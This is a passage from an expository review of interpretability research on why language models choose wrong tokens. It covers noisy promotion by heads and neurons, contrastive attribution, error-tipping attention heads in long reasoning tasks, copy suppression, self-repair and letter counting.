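Only one head in any of the models, L30H0 (layer 30, head 0) in CodeLlama-7B, passed on all four sub-tasks. It ranked the right token first on nearly every prompt, while the full model averaged 96%. It attended mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis was still open. GPT-2 XL contained a head, L30H16, that passed on one, two and three parentheses, although the full model never produced three parentheses when three were needed.

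Neurons did worse than heads because a neuron can only scale a fixed output vector $v$ by a coefficient $m$ that depends on the input. If $u_t$ is the unembedding column of token $t$, the neuron adds $m\,(v \cdot u_t)$ to that token's logit. A positive $m$ ranks the four tokens in one order, and a negative $m$ reverses it. Only the tokens at the two ends of this order can come first, so a neuron can be accurate on at most two sub-tasks. An attention head doesn't have this limit because it can write along many directions.

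In CodeLlama, the output vector of neuron L19N11 (layer 19, neuron 11) points away from ")" and towards both ")))" and "))))". When one parenthesis is needed, the neuron's coefficient averages −1.04, which reverses the vector and raises ")". When four are needed, the coefficient averages +1.29, which raises both "))))" and ")))". The change of sign lets the neuron distinguish one parenthesis from four, but any positive coefficient raises "))))" more than ")))", even when the prompt needs three. Rai and colleagues use the term noisy promotion for cases like this, where a component raises the correct token and distractors together.

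A second test measured how widespread noisy promotion was. Rai and colleagues counted a component as promoting a token if it gave that token a logit at least half as high as its highest logit for any token. Recall is how often a component promotes a token on prompts where that token is correct. Precision is how often the token is correct when the component promotes it. The token was correct on half of the prompts in each test, so a component that always promoted it would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%.

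Most heads and neurons had low recall and low precision. A few had high recall, but none stood out for high precision. A component with low precision can still help the model choose correctly. If a head gives ")))" a logit of 2.0 and "))" a logit of 1.2 when three parentheses are needed, it ranks them correctly, but the precision test counts it as promoting both. Its common part is 1.6 and its separating part is 0.4. Many such contributions could add up to a large margin if most of the separating parts favor the correct answer.

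### Whether unreliable parts outweigh reliable ones

Rai and colleagues conclude that the models have sound mechanisms but fail because unreliable components add so much to distractors that they outweigh the reliable components, which favour the right token. GPT-2 XL looks like a good example, since more than a dozen of its heads ranked "))))" first when four parentheses were needed, yet the model got none of those prompts right. Pythia-6.9B had only two such heads and got 83% right, so the number of accurate heads clearly does not decide the outcome.

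The ranking test has a weakness, because the right answer is the same for every prompt within a sub-task. A head that always ranks "))))" first scores 100% on the sub-task that needs four closing parentheses and 0% on the others. Most of the heads in the table were accurate on just one sub-task, and some of them may have had a fixed preference instead of a mechanism for matching parentheses. Accuracy on two or more sub-tasks is better evidence of such a mechanism, since a head can only achieve it by responding to the input.

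The test also doesn't measure how far ahead a head puts the right token. A lead of 0.02 logits passes just as a lead of 2 logits does, so L30H0 may have only a small effect on the margin despite its near-perfect score. The comparison with the full model also favours the head, because the head only had to rank four tokens, while CodeLlama had to place the right one above its entire vocabulary. Showing that reliable components were outweighed would require taking the part of each component's contribution that separates the right token from the wrong ones, and adding these up over all components on the failed prompts.

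The template was also narrow. The analysis and test prompts differed only in the three-digit number, and each additional parenthesis came with another "str" and a longer prompt, so a head that tracked the number of "str"s or the prompt length would have scored as well as one that matched parentheses. L30H0's attention is consistent with real matching, but the first function with an open parenthesis in this template is always "print". Rai and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated their method's effectiveness, and that their additive picture may leave out components that suppress noise.

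The best support for their account is that amplifying the most reliable heads, with a method they call RASteer, raised accuracy to about 100% in nearly all the failing models. GPT-2 Small was an exception when four parentheses were needed, even though its leading heads had about the same mix of precision and recall as those of GPT-2 Medium, where amplification worked. Rai and colleagues could not explain the difference, so it must depend on something their two tests don't measure.

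Results from a different task suggest that a component's reliability is not fixed. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters on streams of letters. The model had to decide whether each letter matched the one *N* places earlier. When models reported a true match as a non-match, with *N* from 2 to 4, the five heads that mattered most for the task attended to the wrong place in only 7 to 16% of cases.

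In another 27 to 43% of the misses, the heads' outputs favoured the right answer, but the later layers did not preserve it. These misses fit the idea that other parts of the model override components that work correctly. In 41 to 57%, the heads that normally carry out the task produced the error themselves: they attended to the right letter but still wrote output that favoured the wrong answer.

Gong also tested where the interference came from. Sharpening the attention of the top three heads raised *d′*, a measure of how well a model tells matches from non-matches, by a median of only 0.05. Halving the information about the identity of every earlier letter except the right one raised it by a median of 0.60 and helped in 42 of the 43 combinations of model and *N*. Removing random directions had no effect. Gong's explanation is that many heads in many layers write the distracting letters into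 the stream, so cleaning up a few heads removes little of the interference. The second intervention requires knowing the right letter, so it can test this explanation but cannot be used to fix the model.

### Explaining the gap between a wrong token and the right one

If only the part that separates the two candidates changes the margin, an explanation of an error should target the gap between the two tokens' scores, not the wrong token's score alone. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) brought this approach to language models. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary attribution methods, which estimate how much each input word contributed to a prediction, tend to attribute this one mostly to "from". That word explains why the next word should end in "-ing", but not why GPT-2 prefers "barking" to "crying" or "walking".

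Yin and Neubig instead attributed the difference between two tokens' scores to the input words. This identified "dog" as the reason for predicting "barking" over "crying", and "stop" as the reason for predicting "barking" over "walking". On sentences where grammar determines which earlier word should matter, contrastive attributions generally located that word better than ordinary ones. Because the method subtracts one score from the other, it leaves out whatever made both candidates plausible. Chughtai and colleagues make the same point about the John and Mary puzzle, where the difference in logits shows how a model chooses which name to write but not how it works out that a name is needed.

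In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on ordinary benchmark failures of small Qwen3 models. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have put the answer back on a correct path, and they required a gap of more than one logit between the two. They found such a pair for only 20.8% of the failures on IFEval (following instructions), 17.0% on GAIA2 (acting as an agent), 40.7% on MATH (mathematics) and 19.6% on EvalPlus (programming). On IFEval and GAIA2, they excluded about two thirds of the failures because no single replacement token met the standard.

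For the remaining cases, Tan and colleagues traced the gap in logits back through the layers. At each step they divided it among the states that had fed into it, until every input token had a share. Across IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, these shares alone made the error clear in 34 of 57 cases. In the other cases, the researchers also examined how the shares had flowed between layers. In a first round of labelling, they found an intelligible cause in 18 of 21 cases on IFEval, 12 of 19 on EvalPlus and 5 of 16 on MATH.

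If those proportions are typical of the usable cases, the method explained roughly 12 to 18% of all failures on these three benchmarks. This estimate is uncertain because the annotators had to judge what counted as "intelligible". Before discussing their criteria, the two annotators agreed on the outcome in only 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. Agreement on EvalPlus later rose to 88%.

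The most common cause was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant part of the prompt. When asked for a Japanese travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, Qwen3-0.6B began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, where "and" would have been acceptable. The word "commas" in the instruction contributed nothing towards "and" in this model, though it clearly did contribute in Qwen3-4B.

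In another failure, two candidates gained support together. The prompt asked Qwen3-0.6B to repeat a request word for word and then suggest names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model should have opened the brackets, but it kept copying the prompt and wrote "First". Support from the brackets in the prompt jumped at layer 16 of 28 and briefly exceeded support from the word "First". Both grew in later layers, and "First" finished 5.25 logits ahead.

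Tan and colleagues also tested whether the input tokens they had identified influenced the errors. In 60 failures from all four benchmarks, they masked the highest-ranked tokens one after another until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This worked every time and took 1.7 masked tokens on average, compared with 3.7 for a simpler method that sometimes failed. However, the new prediction was not necessarily correct, and knowing which words drove an error does not always make the error understandable.

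On one MATH problem, Qwen3-0.6B wrote "0" after "$(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$", where the next digit should have been "1". The contributions of individual input tokens and their flow between layers did not explain the error. Tan and colleagues suspect that explaining it would require tracing the calculation through single neurons. In another MATH failure, the preference for the wrong token came overwhelmingly from the first input token, which carries no information about the problem.

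## How a few attention heads tip the balance in long chains of reasoning

The coin puzzle with Matthew and Alexander comes from a study by Li and colleagues, which traced one kind of error in the model's output to individual attention heads. They asked why models fail at otherwise manageable tasks when a problem takes more steps than the examples in training. Multiplying by an eight-digit number, for example, takes the same skill as multiplying by a two-digit number, applied more times, yet accuracy drops sharply. They concluded that heads in the early and middle layers push the model towards either the right or the wrong token, and that a small group of later heads then writes both tokens into the residual stream.

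### Seven tasks whose errors gather at a few tokens

Li and colleagues built seven tasks of adjustable length and used worked examples to steer the models towards a fixed layout. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B without its long reasoning mode, and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters). For each wrong solution, they found the first wrong token and classified the mistake. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. It lists the kinds of mistake that each caused at least 30% of the errors or, in two-part entries, the main pair.

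| Task and length | Accuracy | Main errors | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track a coin through 50 turns | 46.2% | Wrong name | 78.6% |
| Multiply a three-digit by a six-digit number | 40.0% | Wrong digit of the multiplier, wrong shift | 96.3% |
| Join the last letters of 10 words | 2.0% | Letter added wrongly to the string | 52.1% |
| Follow 30 folder commands in a Python program | 53.0% | Wrong command, wrong folder depth | 56.4% |
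| Add and subtract 50 numbers | 41.0% | Wrong term of the sum | 76.3% |
| Add up the objects in 30 sentences | 52.0% | Wrong name | 96.2% |
| Count which of 20 students are working at a given time | 1.5% | Wrong time, wrong judgement of whether it fits | 100% |

As the tasks grew longer, these mistakes multiplied while the others changed little. In many of them, the model fails to pick the right item from a list, such as the next name or the next term of a sum.

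Phi-3 also mostly wrote wrong names in the coin puzzle (73.8% of its errors), but in 72.4% of LLaMA3-8B's errors, the model tracked the coin to the end and then miscopied its final state. Qwen3-8B solved 98.8% of the puzzles, leaving few errors to study. The detailed analysis covers the wrong names in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Late heads that write both names

To find the heads that write the answer, Li and colleagues took the stream at the last position just after a layer's heads had added their outputs. They applied the logit lens to it and noted the probability of the token that the model went on to produce. Then they subtracted one head's output from the same state and applied the lens again. If $h$ is the state, $a$ the head's output and $p_t$ the lens probability of token $t$, the head's score is

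$$s = \frac{p_t(h) - p_t(h - a)}{p_t(h)}.$$

A score of 0.8 means that removing the head cuts the token's lens probability to a fifth of its original value. For a token that is still improbable, this means the head raises its logit by about 1.6 relative to the rest of the vocabulary.

The division matters because lens probabilities stay tiny until the last few layers. Without it, nearly all the top heads came from the last two or three layers, although the names rose in the lens ranking between layers 20 and 26. Li and colleagues preferred the divided score partly because it picked heads from layers 20 to 26, so the match between the heads' depth and the names' rise is not independent evidence.

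A few heads had average scores of about 0.8 over ten right and ten wrong predictions, whereas the highest average for tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary was about 0.06. Six of the ten top heads for right predictions were also among the top ten for wrong ones. Two random sets of ten out of 784 heads would share 0.13 heads on average, so the model uses many of the same answer-writing heads whether the name it produces is right or wrong.

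That overlap would also occur if each head wrote only one name per run, so Li and colleagues applied the lens directly to the outputs of two of these heads, L22H1 (layer 22, head 1) and L23H11, in the error cases. Among the more than 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the wrong name had an average rank of 2.47 and the right name 4.33. Both heads raise the right name along with the wrong one, which is noisy promotion within a single head's output. In the stream as a whole, the two names start below rank 10,000 and enter the top ten together across layers 20 to 26 (the model has 28 layers, numbered from 0).

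A head that raised every name in the list would also put Matthew and Alexander near the top. Their ranks would therefore be more informative if compared with the rank of a name that is wrong at step 40 but occurs about as often as Matthew.

Li and colleagues also point to the model's uncertainty. In the coin puzzle, the entropy of Qwen2.5-7B's predictions averaged 0.000 when it was right and 0.097 when it was wrong. But 0.097 is still low, about what two tokens with 98% and 2% of the probability would produce. The average may combine a few near ties with many confident errors, but it hardly suggests that the right name usually had almost as much probability as the wrong one. Phi-3's errors look more like competition between answers, with an average entropy of 0.512, about what a split of 79% to 21% would produce.

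### Early heads that favour one outcome

To find heads that influence the answer indirectly, Li and colleagues knocked out each of Qwen2.5-7B's heads in turn, at every position, and measured how much the probability of the model's original token fell. They again averaged over ten right and ten wrong predictions.

Ten "basic heads", eight in the first layer and two in layer 3, were necessary for both right and wrong predictions. The other influential heads formed two nearly disjoint sets, which Li and colleagues call correct processing heads (those that supported right predictions) and erroneous processing heads (those that supported wrong ones).

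In the error cases, removing L0H0, L0H1, L0H7 or L13H14 individually raised the right name's probability by about 0.6 on average. The ten heads whose removal raised it most were exactly the erroneous processing heads.

Li and colleagues repeated the test on fresh samples of 100 wrong and 300 right predictions from the coin puzzle and from multiplication. Removing L0H0 corrected wrong names, removing L3H11 corrected wrong digits, and removing L15H15 corrected wrong shifts. Most of the originally correct predictions stayed correct. In the other models and tasks, they tested ten errors for each kind of mistake and also found single heads whose removal raised the right token's probability.

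Removing L0H7 changed the answer and also shifted the outputs of two late heads, L22H1 and L23H11, toward the right name and away from the wrong one. These heads were evidently passing on a preference that depended on the first layer, so the balance between the names seen from layer 20 onward was largely set much earlier.

Li and colleagues then repeated their search for correct processing heads on the rescued predictions. Of the top 15 heads, 14 (93.3%) matched those behind originally correct predictions. They infer that the mechanism for the right answer was present all along and that the erroneous heads had overridden it. The overlap may be less striking than it looks, because the 15 seem to include the ten basic heads, which any prediction needs. If so, only five heads could have differed, and four of them matched.

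The heads that tip the balance are at different depths in different models. For each model, Li and colleagues listed a few heads whose removal repaired errors across five of the tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, five of the eight listed heads are in the first layer, and none is deeper than layer 3. Qwen2.5-14B has seven of ten in the first layer. LLaMA3-8B has only one of ten there, and Phi-3 has none of nine. Most of the heads listed for these last two models are in the middle of the network.

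A first-layer head works only with the tokens' embeddings and positions, so it cannot have worked out whose turn comes at step 40. It can only pass on simple facts about the text, such as which tokens are nearby or have occurred before. Later layers build on that information, so the head has a wide influence. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) studied a small transformer with four layers of four heads. Zeroing any first-layer head after training raised the loss by 3.1 to 3.7 nats, which the paper attributes to these heads' role in reading the input.

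The name "erroneous processing head" is therefore misleading if it suggests that L0H0 computes "Alexander". More likely, L0H0 affects how all later layers process the list, and on these particular inputs they process it better without that head. Two heads in Qwen2.5-7B even have opposite roles in different tasks. L0H3 and L3H11 are both basic heads in the coin puzzle, but both are also on the list of heads to remove, and removing L3H11 corrects wrong digits in multiplication.

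### Testing the causal claim

Li and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero rather than to their average, so the disruption itself might have changed the answer. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) also zeroes heads, but treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs them in some way, not as an exact measure of what they do.

In at least one case, it made little difference whether heads' outputs were set to zero or to their average. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) selected the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and by 36.3% with averages, compared with about 6% for five random heads, so the selected heads evidently carried something specific to the input. But the experiment measured lost performance, while Li and colleagues' main claim is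 about repair, for which they used zeros.

Repair is harder to explain as a side effect of zeroing a head. If zeroing merely scrambled the model's choice, the probability would spread over several names. Instead, the right name's probability rises by an average of 0.6, to more than half, and the same kind of intervention left 300 correct predictions largely intact. This is good evidence that zeroing the head removes an obstacle to the right answer on these inputs.

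If removing a component raises the correct token's logit, that is better evidence that the component was holding the token back than that it was producing the wrong answer. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up the direct contributions of components to the predicted token's logit in 18 models. The contributions against the token were a median of seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. Oskin attributes them to carrying the residual stream between layers and keeping it organised, rather than to a rival circuit. Removing a component can therefore raise a token's logit even if the component had no connection with any particular competitor.

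Part of the result also follows from how Li and colleagues chose the heads. They defined erroneous processing heads as those whose removal lowers the wrong token's probability most. When two names hold nearly all the probability, lowering one raises the other by almost the same amount, so the perfect match between these heads and those whose removal most raises the right name's probability is nearly guaranteed.

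Ten examples are also few for ranking 784 heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that selecting components can turn small fluctuations in their scores into large differences between the reported circuits. Li and colleagues address this concern fairly well, since they found similar heads with five, ten or more examples and confirmed the effect on new examples, though the new examples covered only two tasks in one model.

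It is still unclear whether other heads in the same layers would do as well. In the coin puzzle, at least 11 of the 28 first-layer heads have a strong effect in one direction or the other, so a random head from anywhere in the network is too lenient a comparison. Huang (2026) used a stricter test in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, picking the five most important heads for a copying task in GPT-2 Small on half of the data and testing them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for heads drawn from the whole network and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers.

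Four of Huang's five heads were in the first two layers, much like those in Qwen2.5-7B. The five heads had a real effect, but Huang could not establish that it was specific to copying. Compared with random heads, their effect was larger on copying than on an arithmetic task, but the difference had a p-value of 0.078, which rose to 0.274 in a larger rerun.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found the same difficulty in five models with two to four billion parameters. They identified the most important attention heads and MLPs for each of six tasks. Removing a task's own components lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than removing another task's components, depending on how they measured importance. Their conclusions also held when they replaced the components' outputs with averages instead of zeros.

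Li and colleagues see heads that recur across tasks as signs of a shared error mechanism, but these heads could equally be general-purpose ones whose removal disturbs any close decision. The selection procedure also favoured recurring heads, because it searched for a small list that covered every main kind of error. The best head to remove varies from case to case, so TCR, the study's correction method, includes a trained selector.

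The near-complete separation between correct and erroneous processing heads may arise partly because effects were measured in probabilities. On correct predictions, an entropy of 0.000 implies that the right name leads by roughly ten logits or more, so a head that changed this lead by four logits would barely change the probability. An erroneous processing head might therefore reduce the right name's lead just as much in successful runs without appearing in the results. Measuring changes in the lead would show whether the two sets of heads are distinct. In Gong's letter-matching task, the heads that normally performed the task caused about half of the errors.

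*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tested math word problems that contained an irrelevant clause and that a model had got wrong. Doubling the output of one fixed set of heads, without removing any, corrected about half of the answers. Doubling also creates unusual internal states, and accuracy can only rise on problems the model had already got wrong, but a recovery of this size makes it more plausible that small sets of heads can determine whether such errors occur.

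### Sign errors that no single head explains

Other long calculations show no such dependence on single heads. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied solutions in which a model wrote a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, and then calculated correctly from there. They tested five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on determinants and integration by parts. They replayed each solution up to the sign and examined which components favoured the sign the model had written.

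Zeroing candidate heads one at a time reduced support for the wrong sign by at most 0.46 logits. For comparison, raising the right name from 2% to 62% in the coin puzzle would take a shift of about 4.4 logits. Most of the direct support for the wrong sign came from MLPs in the last quarter of the network. Several layers contributed this support redundantly, so removing one usually changed little. Removing five layers' contributions together cut the wrong sign's lead in Llama-3.3-70B by 4.25 logits on determinants and 7.09 on integrals.

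The two studies agree that a model uses much the same late components to write correct and wrong answers, but disagree about where the preference between them comes from. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an error inherited from earlier layers would be visible in the middle of the network, where the logit lens showed no consistent lead for the sign.

That inference is risky because in the coin puzzle, the lens also ranked both names below 10,000 until about layer 20, yet removing a single first-layer head could reverse the outcome. Early layers can determine a later choice through information that does not resemble either token. Agarwal and colleagues' single-head tests also covered only selected candidates, so they could have missed an early head with a large indirect effect. Still, their results are a strong reason not to assume that a few heads determine the outcome of every long calculation.

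### Whether more steps make the competition fiercer

Li and colleagues hypothesize that longer problems intensify the competition between heads. A longer problem contains more text to search and more intermediate results to track, and it differs more from the training examples. They suggest that the correct processing heads therefore fail more often, and the erroneous ones, which may respond to local patterns, prevail. Their experiments show that the main errors become more common in longer problems and that single heads can influence those errors, but they don't show that this influence grows with length.

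Longer problems would produce more failures even if every step stayed equally hard. In the 50-turn coin puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B's first mistake was a wrong name in about 42% of runs. A constant slip rate of 1.1% per turn would produce that result, and would cause failures in about 10% of ten-turn puzzles. The hypothesis holds only if the slip rate at a single step rises with the length of the problem.

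This might happen because names recur in these puzzles. The ten-turn example that Li and colleagues print uses only four names, and "Then Ethan flips" occurs three times, followed by Matthew the first time and Daniel the second. A model that found its place by matching only the last sentence would therefore retrieve both names, and a longer list contains more such ambiguous matches.

Even much stronger models find copying harder under these conditions. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested leading models on long strings of two symbols and on Python lists. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, and the models did especially poorly on strings with many repeated stretches. The competing names in the coin puzzle may therefore come from ambiguity in the text. If so, the early heads would be important because they help the model track its position in the text.

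Puzzles with fifty different names would distinguish between these explanations. If the slip rate at step 40 fell sharply, repetition would be the main cause. If it stayed high, researchers could compare the same step in shorter and longer puzzles and measure how much removing L0H0 changes the margin in each. Under the hypothesis, the change should be larger in the longer puzzles.

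## When a component pushes a candidate down

In the coin puzzle, two late heads of Qwen2.5-7B raised the logits of both the right name and the wrong one, and the wrong one usually ended up ahead. The right name can lose this way without any component lowering its logit. In suppression, a component lowers a candidate's own logit. Suppression is easy to confuse with the first case because both reduce the right token's probability.

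### Telling suppression from being outweighed

Suppose the correct answer, Matthew, and a wrong answer, Alexander, both have a logit of 5 going into the last few layers. Those layers could raise Matthew to 6 and Alexander to 8, or they could lower Matthew to 3 and leave Alexander at 5. Ethan, another name from the list, stays at 3 in both cases.

| | Matthew | Alexander | Ethan | Margin | Matthew's share against Alexander |
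|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| Outweighed | 6 | 8 | 3 | −2 | 12% |
| Suppressed | 3 | 5 | 3 | −2 | 12% |

Matthew's lead over Ethan distinguishes the last two rows, but the margin and Matthew's share do not. The lead grows from 2 to 3 when Alexander outweighs Matthew, and shrinks to 0 when a component suppresses Matthew.

A change in Matthew's raw logit doesn't show by itself whether a component suppresses Matthew, because only differences between logits affect the output. Raising every other token's logit by 2 has the same effect as lowering Matthew's by 2. Any claim of suppression therefore needs a reference point. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, subtract the vocabulary's average logit from every logit. When the candidates are names, an unrelated name is a more specific reference, because a component may lower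 all names together.

A component can also lower a logit by lengthening the final vector, which increases the normalisation divisor and shrinks every logit towards zero. Holding the divisor fixed removes this effect. If the component's direct contribution to the right token's logit is then negative relative to the reference, the component suppresses that token. Knocking out the component measures how much this suppression matters after later components have responded.

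### Copy suppression in GPT-2

The best-documented suppressing head is L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) in GPT-2 Small. Researchers worked out its mechanism in 2022 and 2023. GPT-2 Small was already old and very small by then, so the mechanism may not be the same in current models.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the prompt "All's fair in love and". Components in earlier layers copy "love" from the prompt, so the residual stream at "and" already favours "love" as the next token. Attention head L10H7 matches this state against earlier positions and attends to the position of "love". It then writes a vector that points away from the unembedding column for "love", which lowers that token's logit. The correct word, "war", gains probability even if its own logit stays the same.

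McDougall and colleagues checked these steps in the model's weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, a state that predicts a token matches that token more strongly than any other. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, at least 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text remained. They could not explain exactly when the head becomes active or how strongly.

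On the whole, the head improves GPT-2 Small's predictions of ordinary text. It also reduces the model's overconfidence, whereas most other heads increase it.

The head responds to what the stream already predicts and what the prompt contains, regardless of which answer is correct. For example, in the John and Mary task, GPT-2 Small correctly answers "Mary", the name that occurs only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced this answer to "name mover" heads, which copy "Mary" to the output, and found other heads that do the opposite and make the model less confident in "Mary". It speculated that these negative heads limit the loss when the model is wrong.

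McDougall and colleagues identify two of the negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, as copy-suppressing heads. They lower the logit of the correct name, "Mary", because it is both predicted and present in the prompt, but not by enough to change the answer. Suppression would help the model choose between the names only if it lowered the logit of "John".

Suppression can also decide the output. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Forbidden Facts*, 2023) told Llama-2-7b-chat to complete facts truthfully without using a specified word. Forbidding the right answer cut its odds more than 1,000-fold on average, compared with forbidding a wrong one. Of the 1,057 components whose outputs add up to the final vector, 35 were enough to reproduce the whole effect. The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word about 20% of their attention, compared with under 1% for the other heads, and they tended to lower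 the score of the token they attended to.

Some of these heads also responded to words that the prompt did not forbid. When the forbidden word was "floor", the model gave "California" a 96.3% probability as the location of the Golden Gate Bridge. Describing the assistant as "from California" lowered that probability to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer.

### Self-repair after a knockout

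Suppressing heads respond to earlier predictions, so their output changes when a researcher removes the components behind those predictions. Removing the name movers in GPT-2 Small makes the residual stream favour "Mary" less strongly, so L10H7 and L11H10 attend to that token less and lower its logit less. This restores part of the lost margin. Other heads also partly compensate by copying "Mary". McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the total compensation to the two negative heads.

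This compensation is known as self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found that when one attention layer is removed, another can compensate. It also found that late MLPs tend to push down the most likely token, so a late MLP that pushes down the right answer may be doing what it does to any leading token.

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair on ordinary text in several model families. They define it as the change in the correct token's logit after a head is removed, minus the change in that head's direct contribution. If a head contributed 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. It varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, in which case removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

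Perhaps 30% of self-repair came from the normalisation divisor alone. Let $S$ be the divisor before the knockout and $S'$ the divisor after it, $z$ the token's original logit and $\Delta d$ the change in the head's direct contribution. If nothing else responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d.$$

Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, which makes $S'$ smaller than $S$ and enlarges the remaining logits. For example, if a logit is 15, the lost contribution is 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. With a large enough ratio, the logit would rise.

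Rushing and Nanda saw the correct token's logit rise in Pythia-160M when they zeroed a last-layer head that had been raising it. No later component could have responded, so the rise must have come from the final LayerNorm's divisor. A rise in the correct token's logit after a knockout is therefore weak evidence that the component was suppressing that token, unless the component's direct contribution to the logit was negative.

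### How a name-suppressing head develops

In the Pythia models, suppression does fall on the repeated name. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested the 160M, 410M and 1B parameter models on the John and Mary task over the course of training. Early on, all three gave "John", the wrong name, the higher logit on most prompts. After 2,000 training steps, the 160M model favored "Mary" on only 31.7% of prompts, although its predictions of ordinary text were steadily improving. At that stage the model was unlikely to output either name, with average probabilities of 2.4% for "John" and 1.2% for "Mary".

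Heads that copied the repeated name were part of the cause. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the margin rose by 0.80 logits in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. When they changed the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads' support shifted to the new name.

The margin of "Mary" over "John" can grow just because the score for "John" falls. Dahiya and Blondin therefore also compared "Mary" with whichever scored higher, "John" or a third name absent from the prompt. Replacing the copying heads' outputs also improved this stricter margin in all three models, but the improvement was statistically clear only in the two smaller ones.

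The early models lacked suppression. In the fully trained 160M model, the most important suppressing head directs 93.4% of its attention at the last position to the second "John", and its direct contribution to that name is −6.22. At the model's low point, the same head directed 0.9% of its attention to the second "John" and contributed −0.03. A thousand steps later, as the model began to recover, the figures were 84.9% and −1.34.

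Dahiya and Blondin then transplanted the trained head's weights into the early model. This raised the average margin from −0.75 to +0.85, closing 35% of the gap to the fully trained model. The same transplant closed 68% of the gap in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model. This is strong evidence that learning to suppress the repeated name helped the models recover. But the head is not solely responsible for the trained models' success, because they still preferred the right name on 78%, 90% and 99% of prompts when the researchers replaced its output with an average.

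### Writers and cancellers in learning from examples

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) looks for opposing heads in tasks that a model has to infer from examples. A prompt might read "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,", where the hidden rule is to answer A if the two numbers add up to more than 7. One family of rules compares numbers in this way, and the other tests whether their sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7.

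Wang selected heads that were sensitive to the labels in the examples, then changed the rule while keeping the final question the same. Wang classed heads as writers if their direct effect moved the margin towards the right label, and as cancellers if it moved the margin away from it. Wang then zeroed each group on 500 new prompts per setting.

| Pythia model and rules | Accuracy | Accuracy without cancellers | Margin change without writers | Margin change without cancellers | Margin change without both |
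|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, comparison | 54.6% | 61.4% | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1B, comparison | 57.6% | 60.0% | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 |
| 1.4B, comparison | 60.8% | 65.4% | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 |
| 410M, divisibility | 55.6% | 59.0% | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 |
| 1B, divisibility | 54.6% | 58.2% | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |
| 1.4B, divisibility | 56.2% | 59.8% | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 |

A joint knockout can be misleading. In the first row, removing both groups from the 410M model left the average margin unchanged, although each group had a substantial effect by itself.

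The accuracy gains are harder to interpret, because the models barely performed the task. If Wang drew the rules and numbers uniformly, a model that always gave the more common label would score about 61% on the comparison rules and 71% on the divisibility rules. Removing heads could raise accuracy by pushing a model towards that label. This might explain why replacing both groups with their average outputs raised accuracy on the divisibility rules to between 64% and 67%, even though the average margin fell.

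The margin results are more consistent, but they do not show that cancellers suppress the right label in the strict sense. A head can reduce the margin by raising the wrong label or by lowering the right one. Most cancellers are also in the early to middle layers, so much of their effect may come through later components.

A head's role can also change from task to task. Wang took the heads that act as cancellers for the comparison rules in the 410M model and tested them on a task that asks for antonyms. Removing them lowered the right antonym's own logit by 1.56, so the same group supported the right answer on that task.

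### Letter counting

The strongest claim that models suppress right answers comes from a study of letter counting. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (April 2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B), Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), LLaMA-3.2-3B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. They used 10,000 prompts, with correct answers split evenly among 1, 2 and 3.

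Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma answered "1" almost regardless of the word, while the LLaMA models spread their answers about evenly over the three numbers. Most instruction-tuned versions alternated between "1" and "2" and reached around 40%.

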